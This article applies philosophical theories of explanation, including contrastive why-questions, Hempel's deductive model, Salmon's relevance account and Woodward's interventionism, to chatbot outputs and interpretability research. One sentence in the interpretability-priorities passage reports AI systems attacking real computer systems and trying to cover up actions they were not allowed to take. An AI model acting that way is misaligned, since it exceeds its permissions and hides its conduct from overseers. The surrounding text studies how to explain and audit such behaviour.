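# Interventionist and Pattern-Based Explanation of AI System Behaviour

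## Why-questions about the outputs of AI systems

Interventionism and pattern-based explanation are two philosophical accounts of what it takes to explain something. Philosophers of science developed them for physics, biology and psychology, and both now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where people often want to know why a system produced a particular output. An interventionist explains an output by identifying factors that, if changed, would have changed it. A pattern-based explanation instead identifies a regularity in the system's behaviour that is hard to see among its low-level details.

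Both accounts call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. In an example from Räz (2024), *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the explanandum is that a window shattered, and a possible explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) traces the interest in explanations to Aristotle, who distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so.

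### What happens when a chatbot answers

Chatbots run on neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a number called its weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. If the fixed function turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron passes on 0. The values that neurons pass on are called activations. The network computes new activations for every input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

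A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It measures the network's error on an example, adjusts the weights to reduce that error slightly, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

A language model is a network that engineers train to continue text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

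P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" should get a high probability. To produce a reply, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model trained only on websites, books and code can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on examples of good replies and on human rankings of its answers.

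The program often picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get different replies, which makes it harder to say what there is to explain.

### Rather than what?

Suppose someone shows a chatbot the review "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged" and asks whether it is positive or negative. The model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to "positive", 25 per cent to "negative" and the rest to other tokens, and the chatbot replies "positive". We can then ask why it gave that answer.

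The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that a why-question can have several meanings, depending on the alternatives in mind. His example in *The Scientific Image* (1980), "Why did Adam eat the apple?", can mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. Adam's hunger is a good answer if the alternative was handing the apple back, but a poor one if the alternative was a pear. Van Fraassen therefore defined a why-question by three things: a topic P, the statement to be explained; a contrast class X, the set of alternatives that includes P; and a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of reason counts. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A must be a reason of the sort R specifies.

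The chatbot's reply has several contrast classes too. If we ask why it said "positive" rather than "negative", a good answer might be that "superb" is a stronger word than "dragged". If we ask why it said "positive" rather than "mixed", the answer may be that the prompt offered only two labels, but that doesn't explain why it didn't say "negative".

The relevance relation matters even when everyone agrees on the alternatives. In van Fraassen's example, a father asks why the porch light is on, and his teenage son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true, but it is impudent unless they are rewiring the house. "Because that token had the highest probability" is the same kind of answer. It may satisfy an engineer checking the program that picks tokens, but it probably won't satisfy the person who wrote the review.

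Some contrastive why-questions have no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that develops from untreated syphilis. A mother who asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not can learn that only he had untreated syphilis. But if the question is why he has it when the other members of his country club do not, and they all had untreated syphilis too, that history does not explain the difference. Random picking produces the same situation in a chatbot. If it labels a review "positive" on one run and "negative" on the next, given an identical prompt, the review and the weights cannot explain the difference, because only the random numbers changed. The review and the weights can explain why "positive" had a 70 per cent chance.

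People who ask why something happened rarely state the contrast they have in mind, so listeners have to infer it. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer the unstated alternative. They divided 200 participants into four groups and showed them all the same fifteen short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose the alternative that a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other three groups judged, respectively, what they expected to happen next, which event was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. The last group's judgements matched the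 chosen alternatives best, accounting for about two thirds of the variation, compared with roughly one third for each of the other two.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the scenes to four language models, fifty times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched people's in twelve of the fifteen scenes, GPT-5.2's in ten, Mistral-7B's in six and Qwen2.5-7B's in five. Guessing among the three options in each scene would match about five. The scenes were everyday ones and did not involve questions about AI outputs, but the result gives some reason to spell out the contrast when asking a chatbot to explain its own answer.

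Räz thinks that not every explanation needs a contrast. A person who asks why a program turned down their application may just want to know how the program works, and if it is a simple formula with a few variables, someone can show them all of it. This seems right for simple formulas. It helps less with a language model, which is far too large to show anyone in full, so the only practical way to begin is to choose a contrast.

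### The review, the network and the training

Even with the contrast fixed as "positive" rather than "negative", people can still ask about different things. Van Fraassen uses an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson to show why. After a fatal car crash, a physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the car as given and considers how the road might have been different, while the carriage-builder does the reverse.

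Questions about the chatbot divide in a similar way. A user who wants to know which words mattered keeps the network fixed and considers different reviews, perhaps one with "fine" in place of "superb". A researcher who wants to know which internal process produced the answer keeps the review fixed and considers different activations partway through the network. Someone who asks why training made the model this way considers whether a model trained on other film reviews, or on other people's rankings, would have said "negative".

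Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes separates the question about training from other why-questions about an output. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) describes a triggering cause as an event or condition that precedes an effect and is regularly followed by it. A structuring cause is whatever made that trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give another example, in which a friend's garage door opens on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. A visitor who learns this will still want to know why anyone wired a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps it was done to cool the house,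 to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke.

The review is the triggering cause of the chatbot's reply, and training is a structuring cause. The chatbot resembles an animal more than a thermostat, since nobody built in the link between "superb" and "positive". Lockery and Stich describe Dretske's example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Before the experiment, the brain state that accompanies the light has no tendency to make the rat press the lever. The rewards create that tendency because the brain state accompanies the light. Training plausibly does something similar to a network, strengthening whatever activations accompany praise as causes of the word "positive", because praise and that word occurred together in the training examples.

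Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that a cause counts as structuring only relative to a particular effect and a background condition that the effect requires. The training run was itself a long series of triggers, each of which changed the weights. The instructions that a developer places before every conversation are a borderline case because they are part of the network's input but, from the user's perspective, part of the chatbot's setup.

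Ludwig also objects to Dretske's use of the distinction. Dretske thought that when we explain people's actions by their beliefs, we cite structuring causes, which lie in their past learning. Ludwig replies that we could explain the actions of someone who had existed for only five minutes and so had no past learning to cite. Whatever this means for beliefs, it is a good point about networks. An engineer who receives a file of weights without knowing how they came about can still find out which words in the review mattered and which activations carried their influence, but cannot find out in this way why training produced those weights.

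### A complete record is not yet an explanation

A neuroscientist can record only a small share of a rat's neurons, and can never put the same rat through the same moment twice. Someone with a language model's weights can record every activation, rerun the same input and get the same probabilities, delete a word from the input, or overwrite a single activation and see what follows. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) makes this comparison with the human brain. This degree of access is the main reason AI systems are so unusual to explain. Most users of a commercial chatbot don't have the weights, so they see only the input and output text and can experiment only with the input.

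Access to a model's weights does not by itself explain its outputs. Mistral-7B, for example, has about seven billion weights and carries out roughly that many multiplications for every token it processes. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner argue that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in particular contexts. They make the same objection to very general descriptions, such as that the model merely predicts the next token. They call this the re-description fallacy. If a chatbot answers "positive", saying that it predicts the next token cannot explain why, because that would be equally true if it had answered "negative".

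Van Fraassen reached a similar conclusion about a being that knows everything. If it had no particular interests, no why-question would arise for it. It would have the information to answer any such question, but he denied that this information is an explanation by itself. He thought a question was missing, whereas Millière and Buckner think an account of the causal mechanism is missing. In practice, a researcher with a full record of one run lacks both. The record shows what happened when the review said "superb", but not what would have happened if it had said "fine". With the weights, the researcher can easily find out, but only after deciding which alternative to try.

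Trying every alternative and reporting all the results would not help either. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete causal explanation of a complicated system would burden whoever received it, so an explanation has to leave most things out. It is hard to say what it can leave out and still explain the system's behaviour.

### Two accounts of a good answer

Knowing the contrast does not settle this. Van Fraassen discusses Bengt Hansson's proposal that a good answer makes the topic more probable than the alternatives are on average. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this standard "because she took vitamin C" would be a good answer to why someone recovered, even if vitamin C does nothing for colds.

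According to interventionism, vitamin C does not explain the recovery if withholding it would have made no difference. The idea that causes are things we can use to control their effects is old. James Woodward gave it its most influential modern form in *Making Things Happen* (2003), drawing on methods that statisticians and computer scientists had developed for working out the effects of interventions. Roughly, an intervention changes one factor in a way that ensures any effect on the outcome comes through that factor. On this view, "superb" helps to explain the chatbot's reply if replacing the word would have changed the reply, or at least its probability.

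The pattern-based view began with "Real Patterns" (1991), in which Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of talking about what brains do. His answer depended on whether the data contain a regularity that allows a shorter description than a list of every detail. Later philosophers, including Angela Potochnik, made patterns central to scientific explanation. Suppose that, over thousands of mixed reviews, the chatbot's label nearly always agrees with the strongest adjective. That one sentence would replace a very long list of reviews and labels, and the reply about the superb acting would be one instance of the pattern it describes. Nobody reading through the seven billion weights would be likely to notice this pattern.

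## The difference between explaining a behaviour and predicting it

Someone who knew that the chatbot's label nearly always matches the strongest adjective in a review could predict its next label fairly well, but it is less obvious that they could explain that label. The leading mid-twentieth-century theory of explanation treated explaining and predicting as two uses of the same kind of argument. Philosophers soon found counterexamples, and AI systems provide new ones.

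### Deducing an event from laws

The theory was the deductive-nomological model, whose name joins "deductive" to the Greek word for law, *nomos*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent debate about explanation began with this model, and Carl Hempel gave its most influential statement. Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), held that we explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and particular facts:

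L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (general laws)

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)

Therefore E (the explanandum)

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the example of a steel ball that moves across a flat table. The law is that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals, the particular fact is that someone brought a magnet close to the ball, and the movement follows. The deduction must be valid and need at least one law, and all the premises must be true. Laws must also be general. Andrés Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes Hempel's remark that laws are not just "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". "Every review on this page is positive" is therefore not a law, even if it is true.

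This schema applies whether or not E has happened yet. An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon. The deduction is a prediction before the eclipse and an explanation afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)* describes the difference as merely pragmatic, in that we already take the conclusion to be true when we explain it, and we make a case for it when we predict it. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, again gave deductive explanation and prediction the same structure. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, if someone had known the premises in time, and that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. In 1965 Hempel still defended the claim that explanations are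 potential predictions, but he allowed that the converse was open to question.

### The flagpole, the barometer and paresis

The flagpole is the best-known example of a valid deduction that doesn't explain its conclusion. If a pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow's length is s = h / tan θ. When the sun is at about 37 degrees, tan θ is 0.75, so a pole 15 metres high casts a shadow 20 metres long, and this calculation explains the shadow's length. We can use the same law to deduce from a 20-metre shadow that the pole is 15 metres high. That deduction is just as valid, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Similarly, someone who sees the label "positive" can infer that the review probably contained praise, but the label doesn't explain why the reviewer liked the film.

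Van Fraassen thought that the right context could reverse the direction of explanation. In his example, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a particular terrace, and van Fraassen said that the shadow's length then explains the tower's height. The man's wish seems a more accurate explanation, since it came before both the tower and the shadow. Similarly, a developer's wish for certain outputs can help explain a model's weights, though the later outputs cannot.

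In the barometer example, a falling reading reliably predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Even a barometer that never broke would not explain storms, so it doesn't help defenders of Hempel to point out that real barometers break and that no strict law therefore connects readings with storms. An activation in a neural network can be like a barometer reading. It might rise whenever a review is favourable, although no later part of the network uses it. A probe, a small predictor trained to read a property off a network's activations, could then predict the label from this activation even though the activation has no effect on the label.

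Michael Scriven argued that we can sometimes explain what we could not have predicted, using paresis as his example. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor can't predict that a particular patient will. But if the patient does develop it, the doctor can cite the syphilis to explain why. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is not an adequate explanation, because paresis so rarely follows it.

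Van Fraassen's contrasts resolve much of this disagreement. Scriven was right about the contrast with the eldest son's healthy brothers, and Hempel about the contrast with the other members of the country club. To explain the second contrast, a doctor would need the information that would have made the prediction possible.

### Running an exact copy of a model

AI makes it possible to separate prediction from explanation more sharply than barometers do, because engineers can copy a model exactly. The argument runs as follows:

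1. Given the same input, an exact copy of a model produces the same output as the original every time.
2. Someone who runs the copy can therefore predict any output of the original.
3. Running the copy does not tell them why the original produces that output.
4. So predicting a system's outputs, even perfectly, is not sufficient for explaining them.

Premise 1 is true only if the copy shares more than the original's weights. If the program picks tokens at random, the copy needs the same random numbers. It also needs to add numbers in the same order, because computers round the results. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a slightly larger result than adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips may group them differently, which can be enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. Engineers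 can remove these differences by fixing the hardware, the order of addition and the random numbers, so the premise holds for a copy that matches the original in all these respects.

An engineer can use a copy of a system to predict what the original will do. If she runs the copy on a review in the morning and gives the original the same review in the afternoon, she knows the label before the original produces it. One could still object to premise 2 that she can't predict the labels of reviews she hasn't yet put through the copy. But the argument needs only one output at a time, and most people only want one output explained.

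Her prediction fits Hempel's schema. The law is that any two machines that correctly run the same deterministic program on the same input produce the same output. The facts are that both machines run this program, that both receive this review, and that the copy produced "positive". It follows that the original will produce "positive" too. But the copy's label doesn't explain the original's label, so not every good prediction can serve as an explanation. The two labels agree because the review and the weights cause both, just as air pressure causes both the barometer's reading and the storm.

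Premise 3 is the most open to attack. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a list of all the weights and input values, together with the steps from them to the output, explains the output. An engineer with a copy has all of this, but she doesn't need it to make her predictions. If the copy were sealed in a box with only a keyboard and a screen, she would predict just as well but have no explanation, even by this generous standard. Premise 3 is therefore true as long as running the copy means only reading its output.

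The engineer can still use the sealed copy to look for an explanation. If she replaces "superb" with "fine" and the label changes, she has learned that the label depends on that word. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, two philosophers whose work Páez discusses, equate understanding with the ability to tell what would have happened if things had been different. The engineer can't work out such answers about the review herself. She has to type in each changed version and run the chatbot again, though being able to get every answer this way might make her seem to understand the chatbot completely by their standard. She begins to explain the label when she compares runs and notices which changes to the review affect it.

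### A surrogate that matches every output

A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the outputs of a complex one. We can give a similar argument about it:

1. A surrogate produces the same output as the original on every input.
2. Someone who has the surrogate can therefore predict any output of the original.
3. The surrogate may reach its outputs by a different process.
4. So matching every output is not sufficient for explaining how the original produces them.

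Probably no simple surrogate satisfies premise 1 for a large model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original. Researchers know only that a surrogate matches the model on the inputs they tried. For example, a bank's model might approve loans based on income, and all the rich applicants in the test might live in one postcode. A surrogate that uses only postcodes could match every decision in the test and then fail on the first rich applicant from another postcode.

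If a surrogate matched the original on every possible input, anyone who had it could predict the original perfectly, as premise 2 states. Rudin is right that such a surrogate could replace the original, but the two could still work differently inside, so premise 3 would still be true. For example, one program might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they would agree for any other number in place of 100, but it would be wrong to say that the first program got its answer by multiplying.

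The conclusion is about how the original produces its outputs. Someone might instead ask which words in the review mattered, and a surrogate that matches the original on every input gives the same label as the original for every change of wording. Páez regards surrogates as always false, which seems too strong for this case, although it is a fair description of the ones people build. The sealed copy also matches every output, but a person can read a simple surrogate's rule and see which words matter without trying them all.

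### One answer in thirty

Random outputs need separate treatment. Suppose someone gives the chatbot the review "A superb film, though it dragged a little" 30 times, and it answers "positive" 29 times and "negative" once. Can they explain the one "negative" answer, or only how often it occurs?

Thirty runs don't even establish the rate very well. The true chance of "negative" could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 per cent. Someone with the weights can calculate it directly, so let us assume it is exactly 1 in 30.

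For cases like this Hempel had a second model, the inductive-statistical one, which replaces strict laws with statistical ones. The premises give the explanandum a probability r instead of guaranteeing it, and Hempel required r to be very high, so that we would have expected the event. On this view we can explain each of the 29 "positive" answers but not the "negative" one. This is odd, because we know just as much about how the "negative" answer came about. The model assigned the two probabilities, and the program picked an answer. Erasmus and colleagues accept explanations that give their explanandum a low probability, though they consider them less good.

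Wesley Salmon proposed to drop the requirement of high probability and ask which factors make a difference to the probability. Among cases of kind A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome E if

P(E | A and C) ≠ P(E | A)

Suppose the chance of "negative" would be only 1 in 300 without the words "though it dragged a little". Those words are then relevant to the rare answer, even though they never make it likely. Salmon also required dividing the cases until no further factor changes the probability. The same facts therefore explain whichever answer occurs, "negative" or "positive", which some philosophers find hard to accept.

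Salmon's model also requires real indeterminism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* points out, but most chatbots don't provide it. Their programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. For example, a program might answer "positive" when the number is between 0 and 0.967 and "negative" when it is between 0.967 and 1. If the seed produces 0.981, the answer is "negative". This explains why this run gave "negative" when the others gave "positive", but it leaves out the review.

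Another case from the same *Notes to Scientific Explanation* can be adapted to the review. In it, a cat dies because a radioactive source happens to decay. According to a rough proposal based on Woodward's work, the source helps to explain the death if the source was present and the cat died, if the cat would not have died without the source, and if the source has some chance of killing on other occasions. For the chatbot, a researcher can test the second condition by keeping the seed and deleting the words about dragging. The chatbot then answers "positive" for any draw up to 0.997, including this run's draw of 0.981, so the deleted words help to explain this "negative". If the draw had been 0.998, the chatbot would have answered "negative" with or without the words, and they would not explain the answer. This would happen in one out of ten "negative" runs.

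We can explain a single run if someone recorded the seed. People who use commercial chatbots rarely see the seed, so they can explain only how often an output occurs. Longer replies are harder to explain because the program draws a new number for every token, and an early draw can change everything that follows. With more than two possible tokens, the test can also depend on the order in which the program arranges them along the line.

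### Do the classical accounts apply to neural networks?

Erasmus and colleagues think that existing philosophical accounts of explanation are enough for neural networks. According to their "indefeasibility thesis", making an explanation more complex doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable, just as a deduction from a thousand laws is still a deduction. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, but they consider explaining something to be different from understanding it.

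Their example is a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. When a hospital used it, it matched the experts' assessment in 90 per cent of cases. A deductive-nomological explanation of one result would list every weight and input value, add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and deduce the result. An inductive-statistical explanation would cite the training procedure and data to show why the network is probably accurate. They also apply Salmon's later causal-mechanical account, which traces physical processes and their interactions, and the new mechanist account, which describes entities and their activities. For a network, both would describe neurons passing signals from layer to layer.

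Páez replies that the claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever caused the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true description that someone can give. His weakest point is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings fit the training data equally well. The training data may not determine which weights a network ends up with, but anyone who has the weights file can read the one setting it contains, so he is right only about people who don't have access to it.

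Páez has a better objection to the laws, which is that a list of weights describes one particular network, and Hempel refused to count that kind of summary as a law. Defenders could reply that the weights belong among the particular facts, and that the law is the general rule by which any network of this design computes its output. The deduction would still work. Páez is also right that the inductive-statistical explanation accounts for the network's accuracy and not for any single result.

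Páez argues against the two causal accounts, saying that a network's calculations are mathematical, so its "signals" are causes only by analogy. But when a researcher overwrites an activation, the state of a physical computer changes, and the output label may change with it. Páez suggests that an account like Woodward's would suit networks better. Erasmus and colleagues set that account aside because it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they don't think should decide whether something is an explanation.

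Erasmus and colleagues show that neural networks fit the deductive schema, but the flagpole example shows that an argument can fit the schema without explaining anything. They also discuss another old counterexample, in which someone casts a spell on some salt, puts it in water and watches it dissolve. They accept that an explanation that mentions the spell is worse but still an explanation, and they say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way the spell is.

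Recent evidence suggests that a complete deduction of a language model's output would include many neuron activations that hardly affect it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

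### Is explaining AI a realistic aim?

If prediction and explanation differ, people could settle for prediction and control. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott come close to recommending this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the neurons and connections that produce a model's behaviour. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Any explanation short enough to grasp would therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

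Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of neurons that seemed to perform a specific task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those neurons did worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to find patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust them directly, for instance to make a model more honest.

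The argument about size is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in a paragraph. It is much weaker against explanations of a single output, which only need to say why the model produced that output rather than an alternative. The comparison with the weather is also weaker than it seems, because meteorologists do explain storms, by citing cold fronts and air pressure. Hendrycks and Hiscott want general rules at a similarly high level, so they are rejecting only one kind of explanation. Unusual cases are a problem for prediction too, since someone who relies on a barometer without knowing why it works won't know when to stop trusting it.

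Two of the largest interpretability teams have since become less ambitious, though neither has given up. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms to doing work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

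Lindsey gives several reasons to want explanations. AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why they did so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because newer models can solve more problems without writing any.

Another researcher, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, became more optimistic. He had earlier helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, set off a wide debate by arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. The essay reconsiders the evidence that networks store unrelated things in the same neurons. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary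 of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

He also estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

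Cammarata also worked on the Qwen3.6 experiment, which tested the idea more carefully. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a prediction about a neuron, and random text is probably an easy comparison. In a test that comes closer to explanation, they removed a neuron, which made the model worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage they considered repairable, so the descriptions seem to capture much of what the rest of the network uses.

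In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether these results extend to other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 models needs on each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. If this continues, a full account of even one token will get longer as models grow.

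For some purposes it's better to aim only for prediction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to catch harmful text should probably train a classifier. But Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, and a classifier helps little with that until someone knows which behaviour to look for.

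## Interventions on inputs and on activations

A classifier can detect harmful text even if no one knows what its outputs depend on. Interventionists try to find out by changing one thing and seeing whether the output changes. This method correctly shows that a barometer reading predicts storms but doesn't explain them, because turning the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. It also shows that the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, because lengthening the shadow with a low lamp doesn't make the pole taller.

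### What counts as an intervention

Suppose that X is the barometer's reading and Y is whether a storm comes. In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward calls a third variable I, such as the position of someone's hand, an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. When I takes certain values, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
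3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that doesn't go through X.

Holding the barometer needle in place by hand meets all four conditions. A light push fails the second if the needle still moves with the air pressure. Lowering the air pressure over the whole town fails the third, because the pressure also affects the weather directly. Turning the needle down only on days when clouds are already gathering fails the fourth.

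Under the third condition, Woodward allows variables between X and Y to change, since X may affect Y through them. For example, a light switch affects a bulb only through the current, so holding the current fixed would hide the switch's effect. Holding all other variables fixed tests whether X is a *direct* cause of Y.

Woodward then defines explanation in terms of interventions. Suppose the explanandum is that Y has the value y. The explanans consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, set out his requirements for a minimal explanation, which are roughly these:

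1. The explanans and the explanandum are true, or approximately true.
2. According to G, Y takes the value y if an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some intervention would change X to another value, x′, and G correctly gives the different value, y′, that Y would then take.

For the chatbot, G might be "In this review, the answer is 'positive' if the acting is 'superb' and 'negative' if it is 'dull'". G and the fact that the review contains "superb" together explain why the chatbot answered "positive" rather than "negative". This explanation answers what Woodward calls a what-if-things-had-been-different question. Unlike the laws Hempel requires, G can be about a single review, although a broader generalisation may explain more.

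### Changing the words of a prompt

Changing "superb" to "dull" in a review and running the network again is close to a perfect intervention, because the word now depends on the person editing the text and no longer on what the reviewer thought of the acting. Searching a database for a similar review that contains "dull" would not achieve this, because a reviewer who found the acting dull probably complained about other things too, and those complaints could change the label.

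Edits often go wrong because they change two things at once. Suppose a researcher deletes "but the plot dragged" from a review to test whether the criticism of the plot affects the chatbot's label. The deletion also shortens the review, so if the chatbot tends to label short reviews "positive", the label could change because of the length. The researcher could keep the length the same by writing "but the plot gripped" instead, though the word "but" would then make little sense, and replacing it with "and" would be a further change.

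Whether the edit fails depends on what the researcher takes X to be. Any edit is a good intervention if X is the exact text, but the deletion is a poor one if X is the presence of criticism, because it also affects the label by routes other than X. Researchers usually want to know about properties like criticism or politeness, and it is hard to change one of these in a sentence without changing something else.

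Independence can fail too. If the company updates the chatbot between the two runs, the update may have changed the label. Random token sampling is less of a problem, because the random draws don't depend on the edit and their effects average out over many runs. But in a single pair of runs with different seeds, a new label may be due to chance.

### "Had your income been higher"

Companies can explain automated decisions by describing a single change to the input. White and d'Avila Garcez give the example of a bank's system that declines a loan application from Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. The explanation is that the system would have approved the loan if he had earned $35,000. This is a counterfactual instance, a nearby case in which the person gets the decision they wanted.

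White and d'Avila Garcez argue that such an instance explains little unless a generalisation supports it. Two different rules could both produce this one:

Rule A: approve if income ≥ 35,000

Rule B: approve if income + 1,000 × MBA ≥ 35,000

Here MBA is 1 for applicants with that degree and 0 for everyone else. Both rules reject Mr Jones at $32,000 and accept him at $35,000. They give different decisions if he takes an MBA and earns $34,000, which he might well want to know. White and d'Avila Garcez add that no physicist would be satisfied with a list of such instances instead of the equation behind them.

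CLEAR is a method meant to find an equation that covers all the direct causes of a decision, at least for cases near the one in question. It fits the equation to the system's outputs on many altered inputs, then checks it against particular changes. In one example, a network gives a person a 26 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000. Changing the entry for marital status to "married" raises this to 57 per cent, while CLEAR's equation predicts 61 per cent. The difference shows how far to trust the equation for that change.

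Their demand seems to go beyond Woodward's minimal definition, which requires G to be correct about only one change. "With everything else as it is, $32,000 leads to refusal and $35,000 to approval" is a generalisation, though a very narrow one. So the bank has given Mr Jones a minimal explanation, and they are right to concede in their paper's title that such instances explain a little.

Mr Jones faces a separate problem if he wants to act on the explanation. White and d'Avila Garcez cite Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who point out that changing one fact about a person often changes others. For example, Mr Jones might get the extra $3,000 by moving to a new job, and the bank may distrust people who have just changed jobs. The bank changed only the income entry on a form, which is a good intervention on the form but doesn't show what would happen if he actually raised his income.

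### Changing an activation

Overwriting an activation meets Woodward's four conditions more easily than editing a prompt does. The researcher's program replaces the activation with a number, so the earlier layers no longer affect it, and the change reaches the later layers only through that activation. Some researchers add to the activation instead of replacing it. The result still depends on the earlier layers, so strictly the addition is not a switch, but this is harmless because the researcher can calculate the total and could have written it in directly.

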